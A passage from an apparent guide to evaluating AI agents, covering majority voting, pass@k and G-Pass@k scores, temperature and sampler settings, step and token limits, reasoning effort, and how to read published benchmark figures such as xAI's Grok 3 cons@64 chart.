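### When voting raises a score and when it lowers it

With enough votes, the answer the agent is most likely to give wins almost every time, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If its other answers split evenly among three wrong ones, the correct answer is the most likely. Five votes raise accuracy from 40% to 51%, and more votes bring it close to 100%. If instead the agent gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, five votes lower accuracy to 32%, and 25 votes lower it to 15%.

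Accuracy can rise steadily with the number of votes only on questions where the correct answer is the most likely one, so the steady rise described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* can't apply to every question. Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that voting keeps failing on some questions however many samples it uses. On these questions, several wrong answers are each more likely than the correct one. Even a voting rule that gives extra weight to better answers can fail on them if the wrong answers are frequent enough to outweigh this.

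A benchmark usually contains both easy and hard questions. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that its average score can therefore rise with the first few votes and fall with further ones, because scores on the easy questions reach their maximum while scores on the hard ones keep falling. Large changes are uncommon after several votes, however. When Gui and colleagues went from nine to 17 votes on SuperGPQA, scores rose by only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

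*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how majority voting changes accuracy on individual questions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, gave at least 64 answers to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Voting over 64 answers raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

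Both results can be true because a typical loss is smaller than a typical gain. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer, voting lowers its score on that question by 10 points. If it answers correctly 40% of the time and no wrong answer is as common, voting raises its score by 60 points. The largest loss on any question was 47 points, while the gains on a few questions were as high as 66 or 70.

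The 56.6% share of harmed questions mostly reflects how hard the test was for these models. When the vote uses all or nearly all of the stored answers, its result on a question is almost always simply right or wrong. Nearly every question it gets wrong then counts as harmed, provided the model answered it correctly at least once. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of questions, so a harmed share not far below that is unsurprising. The averages are a better guide for deciding whether to use voting.

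The averages aren't strong evidence for voting. Bahuguna set aside 151 questions to confirm the findings from the other 47, and on those 151 Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% both with and without voting. Qwen's whole gain therefore came from the 47 exploratory questions. Its voting score on all 198 questions could also range from 36.2% to 38.3%, depending on how ties were randomly broken. Llama gained about five points on the 151 questions, but it started at 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

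High agreement among a model's answers didn't reliably show that the majority answer was right. When at least three quarters of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% of the time for Llama. Bahuguna also tried stopping after eight answers if at least six of them agreed and otherwise continuing to 64. This saved money because it used about two thirds as many samples as always taking 64, and it was just as accurate.

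*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) recommends reporting the harm from voting alongside the gain. In 12 experiments with small models on mathematics, voting replaced a correct temperature-0 answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of prompts. In one experiment, this made voting worse overall than the single answer.

### Wrong answers that agree in stronger models

Bahuguna couldn't afford to test reasoning models, and cites *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) for evidence on stronger models. That paper tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of financial questions, of which they answered about nine in ten correctly. For 60% of the wrong answers, the model gave the same answer to at least 80% of the reworded versions of the question. In 77.7% of those cases, the answer was the same in every version, so nearly half of all the errors would remain after a vote over the versions. The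 study reworded the questions instead of repeating them unchanged, so it doesn't measure maj@k directly. The two models also shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as chance would predict, which limits what a vote between different models could add.

When a model is nearly always right, majority voting can raise its score only slightly. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models questions from the American law school admission test and found that voting over five responses had no meaningful effect. On the most recent published test, three of the models each missed only one of the 77 questions, and a fourth missed none.

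Reasoning may make a model's wrong answers agree more often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which isolates the effect of reasoning because the weights stay the same. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five tests eight times in each mode. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question were identical. For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, this chance was 38% without reasoning and 51% with it. It rose with reasoning for both models on all five tests.

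Reasoning also leaves fewer questions for a vote to decide. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Althoubi compared four reasoning models with four non-reasoning ones on the mathematics problems. Voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. It added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, because the reasoning models started much closer to 100%.

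Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help. Althoubi tested seven such methods in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none was reliably better than a plain vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time.

Runs can agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another, because a model may tend to give that answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by simulating independent votes that followed each model's usual distribution of answers to a question. For five open models, the simulations reproduced all of the agreement among wrong votes. For GPT-4.1, they reproduced 81% to 93% of it on GPQA Diamond but only 59% to 78% on AIME. Others collected the GPT-4.1 answers using a different process, so the gap may come from the data collection rather than the model. Something shared within each batch of runs would make wrong votes agree more than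 independent votes would.

Voting also misses correct answers that a verifier could have found. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that Llama-3-8B solved 27% of mathematics problems in a single attempt. With more samples, majority voting levelled off at about 43%, while pass@k rose to 98%. The gap is smaller for stronger models. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) ran three open reasoning models 16 times on each of 150 competition problems. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 answers was right in 87.7%.

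When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 answers only 43% of the time, so even a perfect selection method would have failed in most of those cases. Ma and Zhang therefore generated new answers. They had the models write eight programs to solve each problem, and replaced the vote's answer if at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Eight more reasoning attempts by the same model rarely changed the answer. Using a stronger model to correct a weaker one was no better than using the stronger model alone.

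### Counting passes instead of answers

Some evaluators count a task as solved if more than half of its runs pass the grader. This score doesn't correspond to a system anyone could use, because the grader isn't available once the agent is deployed. Anyone who did have such a check would return a result that passed it, even if most runs failed.

With five runs, a majority vote turns a 70% success rate into 84% and a 30% success rate into 16%. It exaggerates the difference between tasks the agent usually solves and tasks it usually fails. The majority-vote score will therefore be higher than pass@1 on a benchmark where most success rates are above one half, and lower where most are below.

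For an odd number of votes, the majority-of-passes score equals the lowest possible maj@k, which occurs when all wrong answers agree. In the four-task example, this score is 54.5% for k = 5. The two scores can differ widely because a correct answer can win a vote with far fewer than half of the runs. Across 104 combinations of model and test, Gui and colleagues found that maj@9 was higher than the majority-of-passes score by a median of 5.8 points. Anyone who publishes a "majority" score should state which of the two it is.

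A majority of passes is more useful as a measure of consistency, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, generalize it for that purpose. Their score, G-Pass@k, is the probability that at least a share τ of k runs succeed. If a task has c successes in n runs, the estimate is

G-Pass@k(τ) = Σ C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k),

where j runs from τ × k, rounded up, to k. Each term is the share of sets of k runs that contain exactly j successes. A threshold just above zero requires one success and gives pass@k, while τ = 1 requires every run to succeed and gives pass^k. For odd k, τ = 0.5 gives a majority of passes. For even k, it also accepts a tie.

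| Successes required out of five | Score in the four-task example | Equivalent score |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 74.4% | pass@5 |
| At least 2 | 68.5% | |
| At least 3 | 54.5% | majority of passes |
| At least 4 | 38.1% | |
| All 5 | 27.1% | pass^5 |

The five scores average 52.5%, which is the agent's pass@1. The average always equals pass@1, because the chances of at least one success, at least two and so on add up to the expected number of successes, which is pass@1 times the number of runs. The individual G-Pass@k scores also show how the successes are spread.

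Liu and colleagues ran models 48 times on each problem in a mathematics benchmark and computed G-Pass@16. DeepSeek R1 scored 83.6% when at least half of the 16 runs had to succeed and 69.5% when all of them did. For QwQ-32B-Preview, the scores were 74.9% and 40.1%. The gap between the two models is therefore 8.7 points under the first requirement and 29.4 under the second, which is the relevant one for a service that needs the same problem solved every time. Several reasoning models scored higher than their ordinary accuracy when only half of the runs had to succeed, although the paper states that this requirement lowers their scores. DeepSeek R1's 83.6%, for example, is higher than its ordinary accuracy of 81.1%. Requiring a majority of runs to succeed should raise the score of a model that solves most problems more often than not.

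The paper also averages G-Pass@k over thresholds above one half into a single score, mG-Pass@k. The formula for this score works only for even k. With k = 5, for example, an agent that never fails would score 80% instead of 100%.

### Voting on short answers from agents

Majority voting works the same way for agents as for single responses if the task ends in a short answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different articles. The agents could search for articles, read them and submit an answer. Mehta then repeatedly drew three of the ten runs and compared their majority answer with the answer from a single run.

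| Model | One run | Vote over three runs | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions where all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting tripled the cost, to between $0.03 and $0.15 per question, and added at most two points. Mehta attributes the small gain to runs repeating the same error, because an early wrong step commits an agent to the wrong path. That fits the results, but using only three votes may also have limited the gain. Mehta contrasts these gains with the much larger ones from voting over single responses, but PaLM's 18-point gain on GSM8K came from 40 votes.

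Mehta gets higher accuracy by letting the agent answer only when all three runs agree. For three of the models, accuracy on the answered questions was 87% to 88%, but these questions are easier than the full set. GPT-5 would answer 55.2% of the questions and get 88.1% of those right, so it would answer just under half of all the questions correctly. In a single run, it answers 79.6% of all the questions correctly. Refusing to answer makes sense when a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer and someone can handle the unanswered questions.

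### Patches and databases

A majority vote over code patches needs a rule for when two differently written patches count as the same. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes two approaches. MarsCode Agent compares patches after converting them into a standardized syntax tree, which removes differences in layout. Augment's agent uses a language model to identify the solution that the majority supports. A language model can recognize patches that do the same thing in different ways, which the syntax tree comparison may treat as different, but the result then depends on the model's judgment. Either approach can still select a bad patch, since several runs may converge on the same plausible but incorrect fix, as *EGSS* (2026) warns in proposing another way to choose patches.

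For this reason, many coding agents replace the vote with a verifier that scores each patch, then submit the patch with the highest score. *SWE-World* (2026) trained a model to predict a patch's test results without running the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, using this verifier to choose from eight runs raised the share of solved issues from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two other verifiers reached only 59.4% and 59.6% with eight runs, so most of the gain depended on the quality of the verifier. All three methods need eight agent runs per issue instead of one, plus the compute to check the patches.

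Scores like these are often called best@k. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) ran an agent 16 times on each of 500 issues and compared its verifier with two reference points. Picking a patch at random has the same expected score as pass@1, and picking with the benchmark's own tests gives pass@k, which no verifier can beat. Unlike pass@8, a best@8 score describes a system people can use, provided they also run the verifier.

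Agents that change a database raise a different problem, because every run has side effects. Five runs of a refund task could issue five refunds. A developer can avoid this by giving each run its own copy of the database, comparing the final states and applying the most common one to the real system. This would be easy in τ-bench, where the grader already compares final states, but much harder in a real shop, because a customer won't hold the same conversation five times.

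The shop could instead vote on a single decision. Just before the agent issues a refund, the software could ask the model several times what to do next and carry out the most common choice. This may catch a mistake at the last step, but it can't correct an earlier misunderstanding already in the conversation, since every vote would start from it. Because the customer sees only one agent and one result, evaluators should treat the agent and its internal votes as one system, run that system several times, and report its pass@1 and full cost.

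## Setting temperature and other inference parameters

Inference parameters are settings that change how a model runs without changing the model itself. They include the temperature, the rule for discarding unlikely tokens, the limits on steps and tokens, and the amount of reasoning a model does before it acts. A poor choice can lower an agent's pass@1 by more than ten points, and a high temperature can reduce it to zero.

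### How temperature and samplers affect the next token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. The software divides each logit zᵢ by the temperature T and turns the results into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T).

This is the same as raising each token's probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T and then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% at temperature 1.

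| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 88.3% | 11.3% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 53.6% | 32.0% | 14.3% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the most likely token.

Real vocabularies can have more than 100,000 tokens, and at most steps nearly all of them would be wrong. Suppose one token has a probability of 95% and 100,000 others share the remaining 5% equally. At temperature 1.5, the first token's probability falls to 13%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 1.4%. Each of the other tokens is still very unlikely, but at temperature 2 the model would sample one of them 98.6% of the time.

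Samplers are rules that discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until they cover a given share of the probability. In the three-token example, a top-p of 0.9 keeps A and B at temperature 1. At temperature 2 it keeps all three, because A and B then cover only 85.7%. Min-p keeps every token that is at least a given fraction as likely as the most likely one. A min-p of 0.1 removes C at temperature 1, where the cutoff is 7%, but keeps it at temperature 2, where the cutoff falls to 5.4%.

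With a large vocabulary, top-p can keep far more tokens than min-p at high temperatures. In the example with 100,000 unlikely tokens, top-p would keep about 90,000 of them at temperature 2, while min-p would keep none because each is less than a thousandth as likely as the top token. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens each rule kept while ten open models wrote long texts. When the temperature was raised from 1 to 2, the median number of tokens kept rose from 2 to about 90,000 for top-p and from 1 to 14 for min-p.

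These counts assume that the software applies the temperature before it discards tokens, as vLLM, SGLang and HuggingFace do by default. Llama.cpp discards tokens first, so each rule keeps the same tokens at every temperature. Two teams that both report "temperature 1.5, top-p 0.9" may therefore have run quite different tests.

### Different runs at temperature 0

Many evaluators choose temperature 0 to get repeatable results, but runs still differ. One cause is the server's changing batch size, which alters the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers store each number with a limited number of digits. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

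The environment can also change what the model reads. *Devstral* (Rastogi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a report on Mistral AI's coding model Devstral-Small, gives the example of file modification times. If an agent lists a directory, the times shown depend on when the evaluation ran, so the model's prompt differs slightly between runs.

One different token can be enough to change the result. In the Django example, two runs split at token 94 and only one solved the task. Runs usually split sooner. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs and recorded the first token that differed. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, the median was token 32 at temperature 0 and token 9 at the recommended temperature of 0.6. For DeepSWE-preview, it was token 56 at temperature 0 and token 5 at temperature 1.

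Temperature 0 therefore delays the split by only a few dozen tokens, and the runs are far longer. It did not make the scores more stable. In all six combinations of model and harness, the standard deviation of single-run scores was at least as high at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperature. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, for example, it was 1.6 points at temperature 0 and 1.1 at 0.2. Ten runs are too few, however, to show that temperature 0 increases variation.

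Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks, because an early difference has more steps to grow. This is plausible, but they measured only one benchmark.

Repeatable runs are mainly useful for debugging a harness. Even perfect repeatability would not make a score more accurate. If every run of a task were identical, the agent would always solve it or always fail it, so pass@1, pass@k and pass^k would be equal. But a trivial change, such as a different time in a directory listing, could still flip the results of many tasks.

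### Effects on pass@1

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each model at the temperature its developers recommend and again at 0.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | pass@1 at that temperature | pass@1 at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 20.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 22.3% |
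| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 63.8% |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% | 35.4% |

DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, far more than chance could explain. The researchers conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. It may instead get stuck repeating itself when it always takes the most likely token, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Devstral-2's scores barely changed, but its recommended temperature is already close to 0, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform at 1.0.

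Temperature can also reverse a ranking. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview leads its base model, Qwen3-32B, by 10.5 points when each runs at its recommended temperature, but trails it by 3.1 points when both run at 0. A team that ran both at 0 for fairness would conclude that the extra training had made the model worse.

The government institutes' joint exercise also found that models respond differently to temperature. Seah and colleagues ran two unnamed models on cybersecurity tasks at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15. Model E succeeded most often at around 0.85 and 1.0, and Model F at 0.55. A statistical analysis of the whole exercise found that higher temperatures lowered Model E's success rate and had no clear effect on Model F's. Model F's peak at 0.55 is therefore only weak evidence that this is its best temperature.

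The two models also used different samplers. Model E could draw any token, while Model F used a top-p of 0.95 and drew only from the 64 most likely tokens. Seah and colleagues suggest that these limits protected Model F at higher temperatures. Their explanation fits how samplers work, but the models differ in many other ways, and the exercise didn't test them with the samplers swapped.

### The best temperature for several attempts

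The best temperature may depend on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that a Codex model with 679 million parameters had its highest pass@1 at temperature 0.2 and its highest pass@100 at 0.8.

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the easy question | 90% | 60% |
| Success rate on the hard question | 1% | 10% |
| pass@1 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
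| pass@10 | 54.8% | 82.6% |

With one attempt, the high temperature lowers the model's chance of solving the easy question more than it raises its chance of solving the hard one. With ten attempts, the model almost certainly solves the easy question at either temperature, so which temperature scores higher depends only on the hard question.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured such success rates for four models on programming, mathematics and social reasoning. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak. On some questions the peak was at temperature 0, and the rate fell steadily as the temperature rose. On the others, the model's most likely answer was wrong, so the rate was zero at temperature 0, rose to a peak and then fell.

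Since the best temperature differs between questions, mixing temperatures across attempts should help. Orly and colleagues calculated the ideal mix for each number of attempts, k, and it beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. Much of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature to suit k, so a team that makes several attempts can tune one temperature and lose little.

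Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, found that temperature matters mainly at very large k. For the small model Qwen3-4B, average accuracy and pass@k at small k hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 1.2, but the differences in pass@k grew as k approached 1,024. They argue that some hard questions are solvable only at certain temperatures, and illustrate this with a problem that the model solved twice in 1,024 attempts at 0.7 and never at 0.9. Two successes are weak evidence, however, because if the success rate were the same at both temperatures, both successes would fall at 0.7 a quarter of the time.

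Neither study tested agents, and few teams run an agent 1,024 times on one task. Rastogi and colleagues tested Devstral-Small on SWE-bench Verified with up to four attempts.

| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 54.6% | 58.8% | 62.0% |
| 0.4 | 42.4% | 52.2% | 59.6% | 62.2% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 59.4% |
| 1.0 | 43.6% | 52.0% | 57.6% | 60.4% |

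Pass@1 barely changes with temperature, and higher temperatures don't improve pass@4. Rastogi and colleagues interpret the table as showing that extra attempts help more at lower temperatures, which they call counterintuitive. Noise is a simpler explanation. If each pass@4 score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which is typical of single-run scores on this benchmark, the best and worst of four equally good settings would differ by 2.9 points on average. The gap in the table is 2.8 points.

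The results make a large benefit from high temperature unlikely. With the same standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval for the change in pass@4 from temperature 0.1 to 1.0 runs from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

Agents may not need a high temperature to produce varied attempts. A Codex model writing one short function at a low temperature will often write nearly the same function on the next attempt. A coding agent makes many decisions and reads a new result after each, so small differences between attempts have more chances to grow. Devstral-Small gained 19 points from three extra attempts even at temperature 0.1. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 came at temperature 0.

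### Temperature and majority votes

If every run gives the same answer, a majority vote returns that answer and maj@k equals pass@1. Lowering the temperature until runs are nearly identical therefore removes most of the improvement a vote could bring.

Some variation helps because the most likely line of reasoning doesn't always lead to the most likely answer. Suppose a model chooses among four approaches to a problem in a single step. At temperature 1, it picks the first approach 40% of the time and each of the other three 20% of the time. The first gives the wrong answer and the others all give the right one, so a single run is right 60% of the time and a majority vote over five runs is right 68% of the time. At temperature 0, the model always picks the first approach, so it is never right. At temperature 0.5, it picks the first approach more often than at temperature 1, so a single run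 is right only 43% of the time and the vote only 37%.

A higher temperature doesn't always improve majority voting. If the model's most likely approach is correct, temperature 0 gives the right answer in one run. Very high temperatures also scatter the votes over many wrong answers and produce more runs with no usable answer. A team that plans to use majority voting should therefore tune the temperature on maj@k instead of assuming that the best temperature for pass@1 is also best for voting.

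### Coding agents above temperature 1

Roush and colleagues tested how long agents keep working as the temperature rises. In their longest coding test, Qwen3.5-9B had up to 500 steps to resolve each of 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They compared top-p, min-p, sampling from all tokens, and three newer rules. Top-H limits how spread out the remaining probabilities can be. P-less sets its cutoff at the chance that two random draws would match. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits are within one standard deviation of the highest.

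| Sampler | Issues resolved at temperature 1 | Issues resolved at temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 46% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 46% | 0% |
| Top-H 0.4 | 56% | 18% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 46% | 48% |
| P-less | 48% | 58% |
| Top-nσ | 52% | 52% |

The ten-point range at temperature 1 amounts to five issues, and none of the sampling rules differed significantly from top-p. At temperature 1.5, agents using min-p resolved 24 issues that those using top-p didn't, and the reverse never happened. A coding agent has to write many commands in a run, and one malformed command can end it. At temperature 2, agents using top-p were writing garbled text instead of commands within a few turns.

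Top-nσ is designed to keep the same tokens at any temperature. Temperature divides every logit by the same number, so each logit's distance from the highest one and the standard deviation of the logits change by the same factor.

Scores can start to fall at temperatures well below 1.5. On LiveCodeBench, where models write programs without acting as agents, Qwen3.8-27B solved 61% to 64% of problems under every sampling rule at temperatures up to 1. At 1.3, it solved 51% with a top-p of 0.95, but about 63% with min-p or the newer rules.

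One result suggests that a high temperature might even help if the sampler is strict enough. On a separate set of 100 issues, Qwen3.5-9B with P-less resolved 33% at temperature 1 and 50% at temperature 2. But with top-nσ in the 50-issue test, the score was the same at temperatures 1 and 1.5. The choice of sampler is unlikely to matter much for agents run at temperature 1 or below.

### Step and token limits

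If the turn limit is too low, attempts that would have succeeded with more turns are scored as failures. Rastogi and colleagues ran Devstral-Small with limits of 30, 50 and 100 turns per attempt, allowing up to three attempts per issue. It resolved 36.8% of issues with a 30-turn limit and 46.8% with a limit of either 50 or 100. Fifty turns may be too few for another model or for longer tasks.

An agent that often reaches its token limit doesn't necessarily need a higher one. In the joint exercise, Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, the harder set of tasks. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate, so it was mostly spending the extra tokens on approaches that weren't working. Model F often gave up early and reached the limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts.

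Seah and colleagues estimated the effect of lower limits from completed runs, counting a success only if the agent had finished within the smaller budget. Returns diminished before 1 million tokens on both sets of tasks. Evaluators can use the same method to choose a limit from one set of runs with a generous budget. The method assumes that the agent would behave the same under a tighter limit, which may be wrong if the harness shows the agent how much budget remains.

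Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that a model's reasoning counts toward the limit on the length of a single response, so a response can end before the model writes any visible text. A harness that scores the empty response as a failure will underrate the model.

### Reasoning effort

Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much they think before answering or acting. Higher effort costs more and doesn't reliably help agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) compared lower and higher effort for four 2025 models in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of the 36, accuracy was the same or lower with higher effort.

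The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, chance would still lower the score in about half of the combinations. The result is therefore good evidence that higher effort does not reliably improve accuracy, but poor evidence that it reduces accuracy. The settings were also modest by current standards, since "high" effort for the Claude models meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens.

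Default effort levels can differ between models. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so a team that leaves the setting out of its requests would unintentionally compare the two models at different effort levels. Anthropic advises developers who switch models to set the effort explicitly and retest several levels on their own tasks.

### Models without a temperature setting

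Users can no longer choose the temperature for several of the strongest current models. Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k (a fixed number of tokens to keep) for Claude Fable 5.2, and some values produce an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless they turn reasoning off. Developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can't set a temperature for those models. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but an agent may perform very differently without reasoning.

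Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, part of the documentation for a web programming framework, warns that Gemini ignores the temperature without returning an error, as does DeepSeek when it is reasoning. With no error to alert them, an evaluator could compare five temperatures on such a model, find small differences and choose a "best" value, even though all five runs used the same settings. As the software developer Vincent Schmalbach points out, a successful request doesn't show that the settings still have their intended effect on the output.

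Evaluators can quickly check whether a service ignores the temperature setting by sending one open-ended prompt, such as a request for a random first name, 20 times at the lowest temperature and 20 times at the highest. If the answers are equally varied, the service is probably ignoring the setting. Evaluators who host open models themselves don't have this problem, and temperature remains an important choice for them.

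### Choosing the settings

The best starting point is the configuration people will use in practice, including the temperature, sampler, effort and limits. If a company plans to run its agent at temperature 1 with a 50-step limit, a score at temperature 0 with 200 steps measures a different system. Without a planned deployment, the developer's recommended settings are a reasonable default. DeepSWE-preview's results show how much a seemingly neutral choice such as temperature 0 can lower a score.

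Teams should tune settings on tasks that don't count toward the final score. Suppose a team instead tries four equally good temperatures on the test tasks. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the best of the four will be about 1.4 points too high on average. Tuning on separate tasks and then running the chosen setting on the test tasks removes this bias. Orly and colleagues found that the chosen temperature worked well even when the two sets of tasks didn't closely match in difficulty, although they didn't test agents.

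A team that tunes on a small set of tasks can detect only large effects. With 100 tasks, three runs of each and the run-to-run variation typical of SWE-bench Verified, it could reliably detect differences of about seven points or more between two temperatures. That is enough to notice DeepSWE-preview's drop at temperature 0, but not a two-point improvement. If no setting is clearly better, the team should keep the default. It should also tune on the score it plans to publish, since the best temperature for pass@1 may differ from the best for pass@10 or maj@10.

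Evaluators comparing two harnesses on the same model should normally keep all the model's settings the same, so that only the harness differs. Different models may need different temperatures to perform well, so evaluators comparing models can use each developer's recommended settings or tune both models on the same tasks, with the same number of candidate settings and runs. Tuning only the new agent and leaving the other at its default settings can give the new agent a higher score for reasons unrelated to its design.

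## Checking what a published score measures

A percentage in a product announcement may be an average over five runs, the result of a vote among 64 runs, or the best score from several settings. Readers can usually find out which by asking six questions in order. Evaluators can use the same questions to decide what to publish.

| Question | What the evaluator should publish |
|---|---|
| How many runs did each task get? | The number of tasks, runs per task and graded runs |
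| How did the evaluators combine the runs? | The name of the score, its k, and the rule for ties |
| Did anything select among the runs? | What made the choice, and what information it used |
| Did anyone repeat or drop runs? | The rule for crashes, refusals and time limits, and how often it applied |
| Which settings did the agent use? | The model version, harness version, temperature, sampler, effort and limits |
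| What did it cost? | The average cost per run and per task, including discarded attempts |

Evaluators often leave some of these questions unanswered. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) assessed ten popular agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and found limitations in how all ten report their results.

### Counting the runs

The number of runs behind a published score varies, and even large developers don't always report it. Anthropic averaged five trials per task for Claude Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Verified, according to Agentpedia. The public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific investigations carried out in a terminal, uses three trials per task, Vellum reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores on dozens of benchmarks without giving the number of runs.

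Arithmetic can sometimes show that a published score doesn't come from a single run. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the score from one run must be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points. Claude Mythos 5's published 95.5% would mean 477.5 solved tasks, so it must be an average, and it does average five trials. The check can't prove that a score comes from one run, because an average can also be a multiple of 0.2. For example, Fable 5's 95.0% equals exactly 475 tasks, but it also averages five trials.

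### The Grok 3 chart

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), published on 19 February, gave Grok 3 a score of 93.3% on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. The label was "cons@64", a majority vote over 64 answers to each question. xAI's chart set this beside a single-attempt score for o3-mini-high, OpenAI's model o3-mini at high reasoning effort. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures.

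| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not in the chart |

Grok 3 led o3-mini-high by 6.7 points when Grok 3 was scored by majority vote over 64 attempts and o3-mini-high on a single attempt. With one attempt each, Grok 3 trailed by 9.3 points. Voting also reversed the order of two xAI models: Grok 3 mini scored higher than Grok 3 on one attempt, but lower when both used 64-attempt voting.

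Tech Edition (2025) reports that OpenAI employees objected to xAI leaving out o3-mini-high's cons@64 score. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company was following OpenAI's own practice. OpenAI had published a chart that mixed single-attempt and cons@64 scores, but Data Phoenix points out that this chart showed o3-mini-high beating the older o1 with a single attempt even when o1 had a 64-answer vote. OpenAI's claim was stronger because the mismatch put the model it was promoting at a disadvantage. xAI's chart favored the model xAI was promoting, and that model's lead disappeared when the scores were compared on the same basis.

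xAI did not hide the single-attempt scores, which were in the same announcement. It also had a fair claim available. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode outperformed o3-mini-high on AIME 2024, on the science test GPQA and on the programming test LiveCodeBench. A chart of single attempts would have shown xAI's smaller model ahead on three tests and behind on AIME 2025.

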